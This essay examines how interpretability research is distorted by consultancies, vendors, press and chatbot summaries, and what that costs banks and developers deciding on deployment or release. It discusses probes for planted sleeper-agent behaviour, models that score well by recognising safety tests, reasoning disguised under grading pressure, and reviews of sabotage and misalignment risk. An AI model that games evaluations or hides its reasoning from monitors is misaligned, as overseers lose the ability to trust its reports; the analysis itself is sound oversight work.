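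His comparison with judges works less well for language models, which can write a convincing justification for almost any decision. A bank could satisfy an applicant with reasons that had no influence on the outcome. The European court's "actually applied" wording and the American rule on reasons both exclude this, so a bank needs a way to check the reasons it gives. It can change the inputs, as in the loan example, or use a model that people can read directly. Górski reports that banks tend to prefer simpler models that are accurate enough. Evidence from inside the model may become another useful check, especially when there are too many possible inputs to test.

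The consultancies' reading is therefore a plausible forecast but not an accurate description of current law. A company can prepare for that possibility fairly cheaply by keeping records of the model's inputs and outputs and negotiating for its supplier's help in an investigation. It has much less reason to buy a tool for examining activations just because a brochure describes the tool as necessary for compliance.

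### What each mistake costs

If a bank that refuses 10,000 loans a year believed it had to explain each refusal with an attribution graph, and each graph took an expert two hours, the work would take 20,000 hours a year, or about 12 full-time employees. If only about a quarter of the graphs gave a satisfying explanation, as in Anthropic's research, about 7,500 would not. The bank could instead have those employees review decisions for customers who ask, which European consumer credit law does require.

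The opposite mistake is to assume that buying an explanation tool is enough. Günther and colleagues describe a 32-year-old applicant who earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account. The bank refuses her a loan and tells her, correctly, that she would have got it with $14,000 in the account. If she saves $5,000 a year and applies again at 34, now earning $55,000, she will have the $14,000. But a complex model may still refuse her, because the bank's explanation only held for a 32-year-old earning $50,000.

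The European court said that this kind of explanation could also be sufficient, so a bank might meet its legal duty and still mislead the customer. Günther and colleagues propose an "explanation card" that says when the advice holds. Their example card, based on German credit data, advises an applicant to raise her savings to 100 Deutschmarks. It says that saving more won't hurt, but that opening a current account, changing jobs or supporting more dependants could change the result. To produce such a card, the lender has to test how its model treats similar applicants, which standard explanation software doesn't do by default.

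## Where the errors enter and which ones change a deployment decision

How much an error matters depends on what the reader is about to decide. A bank could waste the work of 12 employees if it believed it had to explain every refusal with an attribution graph, but it would lose nothing by reading "interoperability" in SiliconANGLE where Goodfire meant interpretability. Who could have prevented an error depends on where it entered.

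### Eight types of error

| Type of error | Example | Who introduced it | What made it easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric swapped | An AUROC above 99 per cent became "over 99% accuracy" | Deloitte, a consultancy | The researchers printed AUROC as a percentage |
| Scope widened | Two planted behaviours became "potentially problematic behavior" | Deloitte | Nothing, since the limit is in the title of the research note |
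| Cause asserted | Goodfire credited fewer hallucinations to changing the responsible parts of a model | Goodfire, in its funding announcement | Nothing, since its own research post describes the method correctly |
| Novelty inflated | "Until now" nobody could read a model's middle layers | IBM, in an explainer | Older methods gave noisier readings |
| Label stretched | A model router became an application of mechanistic interpretability | Martian, the vendor | Researchers disagree about the term |
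| Metaphor taken literally | "A kind of AI microscope" became "reliable microscopes" | Clawdio, a blog | Anthropic chose the comparison |
| Caveat dropped | Circuit tracing gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of prompts | Anthropic, in its summary for general readers | Nothing, since the figure is in the paper |
| One method's failure extended to the field | Less research on sparse autoencoders became less mechanistic interpretability | AI Frontiers, in its newsletter | Nothing, since DeepMind named the method |

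The Andreessen Horowitz letters don't fit the table, because their signatories cited no research that they could have misread.

In three of the eight examples, a company was describing its own work, which goes against the usual assumption that journalists distort what scientists tell them. But eight hand-picked examples can't show how often errors enter at each step. Researchers have measured this for health news.

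### What researchers have measured in health news

In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) examined 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011. They compared each release with the paper behind it and any news stories that followed, 668 in all. They looked for advice to readers, causal claims based on correlations, and conclusions about people based on experiments on animals or cells.

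The researchers rated causal claims on a seven-point scale. "Drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" ranks below "drinking wine might increase cancer risk", and "drinking wine increases cancer risk" ranks highest. They called a press release or news story exaggerated if its claim went further than the paper's.

| Kind of claim | Releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated after an exaggerated release | News that exaggerated after a careful release |
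|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause from correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| People from animals or cells | 36% | 86% | 10% |

The study's figures also give a rough idea of how many exaggerated stories had an exaggerated release behind them. For causal claims, 92 stories followed an exaggerated release and 169 followed a careful one:

- After an exaggerated release: 81 per cent of 92 = about 75 exaggerated stories
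- After a careful release: 18 per cent of 169 = about 30 exaggerated stories
- Share that followed an exaggerated release: 75 ÷ 105 = about 71 per cent

This doesn't prove that the journalists copied the releases, because something in the papers may have led both groups to exaggerate. But Sumner and colleagues hold the scientists responsible for most of the exaggeration, because press releases are the main source of science news and universities rarely issue one without the scientists' approval.

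The universities gained little extra coverage by exaggerating. Of the releases with exaggerated causal claims, 57 per cent got into the news, compared with 50 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) replicated the study with material from 2014 and 2015 and found the same link between releases and news.

Editors can also introduce the error themselves. *Causal interpretation of correlational studies* examines medical news on the website of the German doctors' journal. Of 100 headlines that had a matching press release, 78 stated a cause outright, but the releases for 46 of those 78 did not.

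Press offices can exaggerate less often. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports that 28 per cent of releases about correlational studies overstated causation in 2014 and 13 per cent did in 2015, after the first British study had received wide publicity. The fall may have had other causes, and exaggeration in the news did not fall significantly.

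Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) give better evidence in *Claims of causality in health news*, a randomised trial with nine press offices and 312 press releases. They left 89 releases unchanged, matched the headline and main claims to the strength of the evidence in 64, added a statement about whether the study could show a cause in 79, and did both in 80. News headlines tended to follow the more careful wording, and the researchers found no sign that caution reduced coverage. This gives laboratories some reason to try careful announcements, even if they fear that nobody will report them.

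### Summaries written by language models

Many buyers now ask a chatbot to summarise a paper, which adds another step where errors can enter. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original abstracts and articles. They counted a summary as overgeneralised if it dropped the original's limits on who or what the researchers had studied, changed a result from the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation.

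One original reported that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks among young people with type 2 diabetes, whether or not they were also taking metformin or basal insulin. Llama 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. The summary resembles the finding but omits the dose, the duration and the comparison with a placebo.

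The worst three models, Llama 3.3, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, overgeneralised in 26 to 73 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. The Claude models did best, and their summaries did not differ significantly from the original texts. Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. For 100 medical articles that experts had also summarised for doctors, the odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The models would probably have compared better with marketing writers.

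These models date from 2023 to early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for those in use at the end of 2026. The test is also strict, because it counts changes of tense even when they are harmless. But looking for the three changes can help readers spot possible distortions in anyone's writing. When Deloitte wrote that probes "achieve over 99% accuracy", it left out that the result was about sleeper agents and put it in the present tense. FoxxeLabs made the third change when it told companies to "invest now".

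### What carries over to interpretability

Nobody seems to have coded a large sample of interpretability coverage in this way, though it would be feasible. Sumner and colleagues needed three to four hours to code each press release with its paper and news coverage, so coding 100 interpretability announcements would take 300 to 400 hours.

Until someone does this, the health percentages are a poor guide to how often interpretability writers exaggerate. Anthropic and Goodfire sell products connected with their research, whereas a university announcing a health result doesn't usually sell the product it studied. The health studies also used peer-reviewed papers as their standard, and much interpretability research has not been peer reviewed. The health studies hardly cover consultancies and investors, who do much of the retelling in interpretability.

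The link between announcements and news probably holds for interpretability too. The articles on circuit tracing mostly had the same gaps as Anthropic's public summary. Fortune's reporter filled one of them, so journalists can fill such gaps if they consult the research. A buyer who checks a news story only against the company's blog post will miss whatever the company left out.

### Choosing a model supplier

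Suppose a bank is choosing between two suppliers. One has cut its model's false statements from 40 per 1,000 claims to 20, and advertises that it has halved them. The other supplier's model has always made 15 per 1,000, so that supplier has no improvement to advertise. If the bank relies on the advertisements, it will choose the model that makes more false statements.

Most retellings of Goodfire's result give the reduction without the number of errors that remained, which could cause this mistake. Retellings could cause a second mistake by leaving out the probes, which the bank might not receive.

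Deloitte's advice to prefer suppliers that invest in interpretability could also reverse the bank's choice of supplier, since the brochure supports it with an accuracy figure that isn't in the research. The supplier's research is worth paying for only if it has improved the model or if the bank gets a monitor built on it.

Martian's label could reverse the choice only for a buyer who wants explanations as well as a lower bill.

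Other errors don't affect the bank's decision. It can still pick the right supplier if it believes that MIT, rather than a magazine MIT owns, named interpretability a breakthrough, or that nobody could read a middle layer before 2026. Reports that Claude might be conscious don't affect how well it sorts complaints, although some customers may have ethical reasons to care.

Understating interpretability findings can do as much damage as overstating them. A buyer who has read that interpretability failed may see no advantage in an open model, even though the buyer's own engineers could read its activations. If the buyer uses a closed model, they may never ask whether the supplier monitors activations, and so miss a protection the supplier might have offered.

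### Relying on an internal monitor

A company that installs a probe must decide which existing checks it can drop. Suppose its staff now review 5 per cent of everything an AI agent does. If the company keeps the reviews, trusting Deloitte's 99 per cent figure wastes some time and leads to disappointment, because most alarms are false when misbehaviour is rare. If it cancels the reviews because the probe is "99 per cent accurate", the same error has led it to remove a safeguard it would otherwise have kept.

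The widened scope is more dangerous than the swapped metric. Staff will notice within days if most alarms are false, and they can raise the threshold or add a second check. They won't notice misbehaviour that the probe wasn't built to detect, because it sets off no alarm. A month without alarms therefore doesn't show that the agent behaved well.

IBM's remark that researchers watch a model's processes "in real time" could lead a company to plan around a product that doesn't exist. But calling a probe "mechanistic" makes no difference to a deployment decision, as long as the probe detects what the company needs it to.

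A company that believes interpretability has failed may decide not to use probes, and so miss harmful behaviour. If its agents took 100 harmful steps, it could miss 25 to 28 more of them than it would with a probe as good as the best one in Hollinsworth and colleagues' tests. The advantage may be smaller when nobody has instructed the agents to misbehave, but probes also take little compute, so a company with access to activations has little reason not to try one.

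### Explaining a decision to a customer

The errors that matter most concern the choice of tool. A bank that follows McKinsey's guide and believes the law requires interpretability may buy software that can't explain the bank's chatbot. It could have met its legal duty by changing a few inputs and comparing the results.

McKinsey's claim that explainability "ensures" fair hiring could do more harm than a wasted purchase. An employer who believed it might stop counting how many men and women the system rejects, which is the check most likely to reveal unfair hiring. The claim that SHAP shows a doctor "precisely why" a model made a prediction is less likely to change anything if the doctor treats the scores as things to look into.

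Mistakes about circuit tracing, the J-lens or consciousness are nearly always harmless in this case, because a bank can give an applicant its reasons without any of these methods.

Two underclaims can do harm. A bank that thinks nobody can explain AI may tell its customers so, when it could have given them a true and useful answer. An analyst who accepts Deloitte's statement that random outputs prevent researchers from studying "clear causal relationships" might never try the repeated runs that explained the label in the missing-salaries example.

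### Releasing a new model

Developers decide whether to release a model, and outsiders increasingly check their reasons. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. In February, it had called the risk very low. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, most press coverage led with that change, though the site's reporter thought the section on biological and chemical weapons was more serious.

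Anthropic bases the argument on eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to be very capable of acting covertly, that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misbehaviour.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of the testing organisation METR reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

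Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but they thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, and gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. The examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version gave them a lower opinion of its monitoring than the public evidence alone would have.

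Interpretability evidence seems to have contributed little. None of Anthropic's eight claims is specifically about it. It would count mainly towards the alignment assessment, in which investigators test a model's behaviour and have sometimes also read its activations. That assessment is one of four reasons Anthropic gives for thinking that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. Jurkovic and colleagues relied mostly on the models' limits, so a better probe or lens would probably not have changed their conclusion.

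This matters because limits on capability don't last. A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly the argument could weaken:

risk = chance that the model could do the harm × chance that it is misaligned × chance that safeguards fail

- Limited model: 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent
- Capable model: 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05, or 5 per cent

The risk is 50 times higher, although the evidence about alignment and safeguards hasn't changed. To bring it back to 0.1 per cent, the developer would have to reduce the product of the other two numbers by a factor of 50. Interpretability could help by revealing misalignment or improving monitors, but only if it is much more reliable than the tests so far suggest.

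METR had relied on similar evidence before. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it accepted the company's conclusion about Claude Opus 4 partly because the model's capabilities were limited. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, it agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but doubted that the alignment assessment was sensitive enough. The model might have behaved better because it recognised the tests, and the assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour. METR added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence a developer doesn't have when deciding on a first release.

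A writer could summarise the October review as "independent experts agree that Claude is low-risk". That would be defensible, but an official might conclude that the safeguards had passed an inspection and approve a more capable model on the same grounds. Omitting the reason for the agreement could therefore reverse the decision on the next model, even if it doesn't affect the decision on this one. Claiming that researchers had solved the black box problem, or suggesting that Amodei's "MRI for AI" already exists, could have the same effect.

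Claiming that internal evidence is too unreliable to consider would be a harmful understatement. A developer who believed that would have ignored the steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and accepted a perfect score that depended partly on the model recognising the tests. In its review of Opus 4.6, METR asked Anthropic to look more deeply into this problem and into reasoning that a model might disguise.

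A model's written reasoning may not fill the gap. In his commentary on the August report, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz highlights the company's disclosure that it had exposed chains of thought to grading pressure, in his words "quite a lot". Such pressure may teach a model to write reasoning that looks good to the grader.

If a journalist calls the J-space a "brain space" or IBM gets the history of the logit lens wrong, the error makes little difference to a release decision. People can also ask whether Claude would sabotage its users' work without first settling whether it is conscious.

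Outsiders often can't compare the claim with its source. METR also examined how far AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of July 2026 had crossed the company's own early warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk was low. The accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers. That may be true, but readers still have to take METR's word for what the evidence showed.

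Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the problem starts earlier, because AI companies don't usually make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. An auditor can't check whether a company kept a promise unless the promise is precise.

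### Questions for a vendor

- **At the threshold you use, how many alarms are false and how many bad cases do you miss?** Deloitte gave a single figure and called it accuracy.
- **Which kinds of misbehaviour did you test, and had anyone planted them?** Deloitte's detector had found only behaviour that researchers had trained into the models.
- **How many errors remain per 1,000 claims, in exactly the version we would receive?** Goodfire's 58 per cent applies to a model with probes attached.
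- **What gets worse if you switch off the part that reads activations?** Martian never showed that its router depended on interpretability.
- **On what share of attempts did the method tell you something useful?** Anthropic left this figure out of its summary of circuit tracing.
- **Which simpler method did you compare it with, and did that method also read activations?** Readers of the AI Frontiers essay could not tell that the winner in DeepMind's test was a probe.
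- **Which legal provision requires this tool, and could we comply by testing inputs instead?** Several consultancies and vendors treat a duty to explain an output as a duty to examine the model.
- **How often did the model recognise your safety tests, and how did it behave when you suppressed that recognition?** Sonnet 4.5's perfect score did not survive this check.
- **Where can our engineers read the research?** Andreessen Horowitz cited none when it told governments that the black box problem was resolved.
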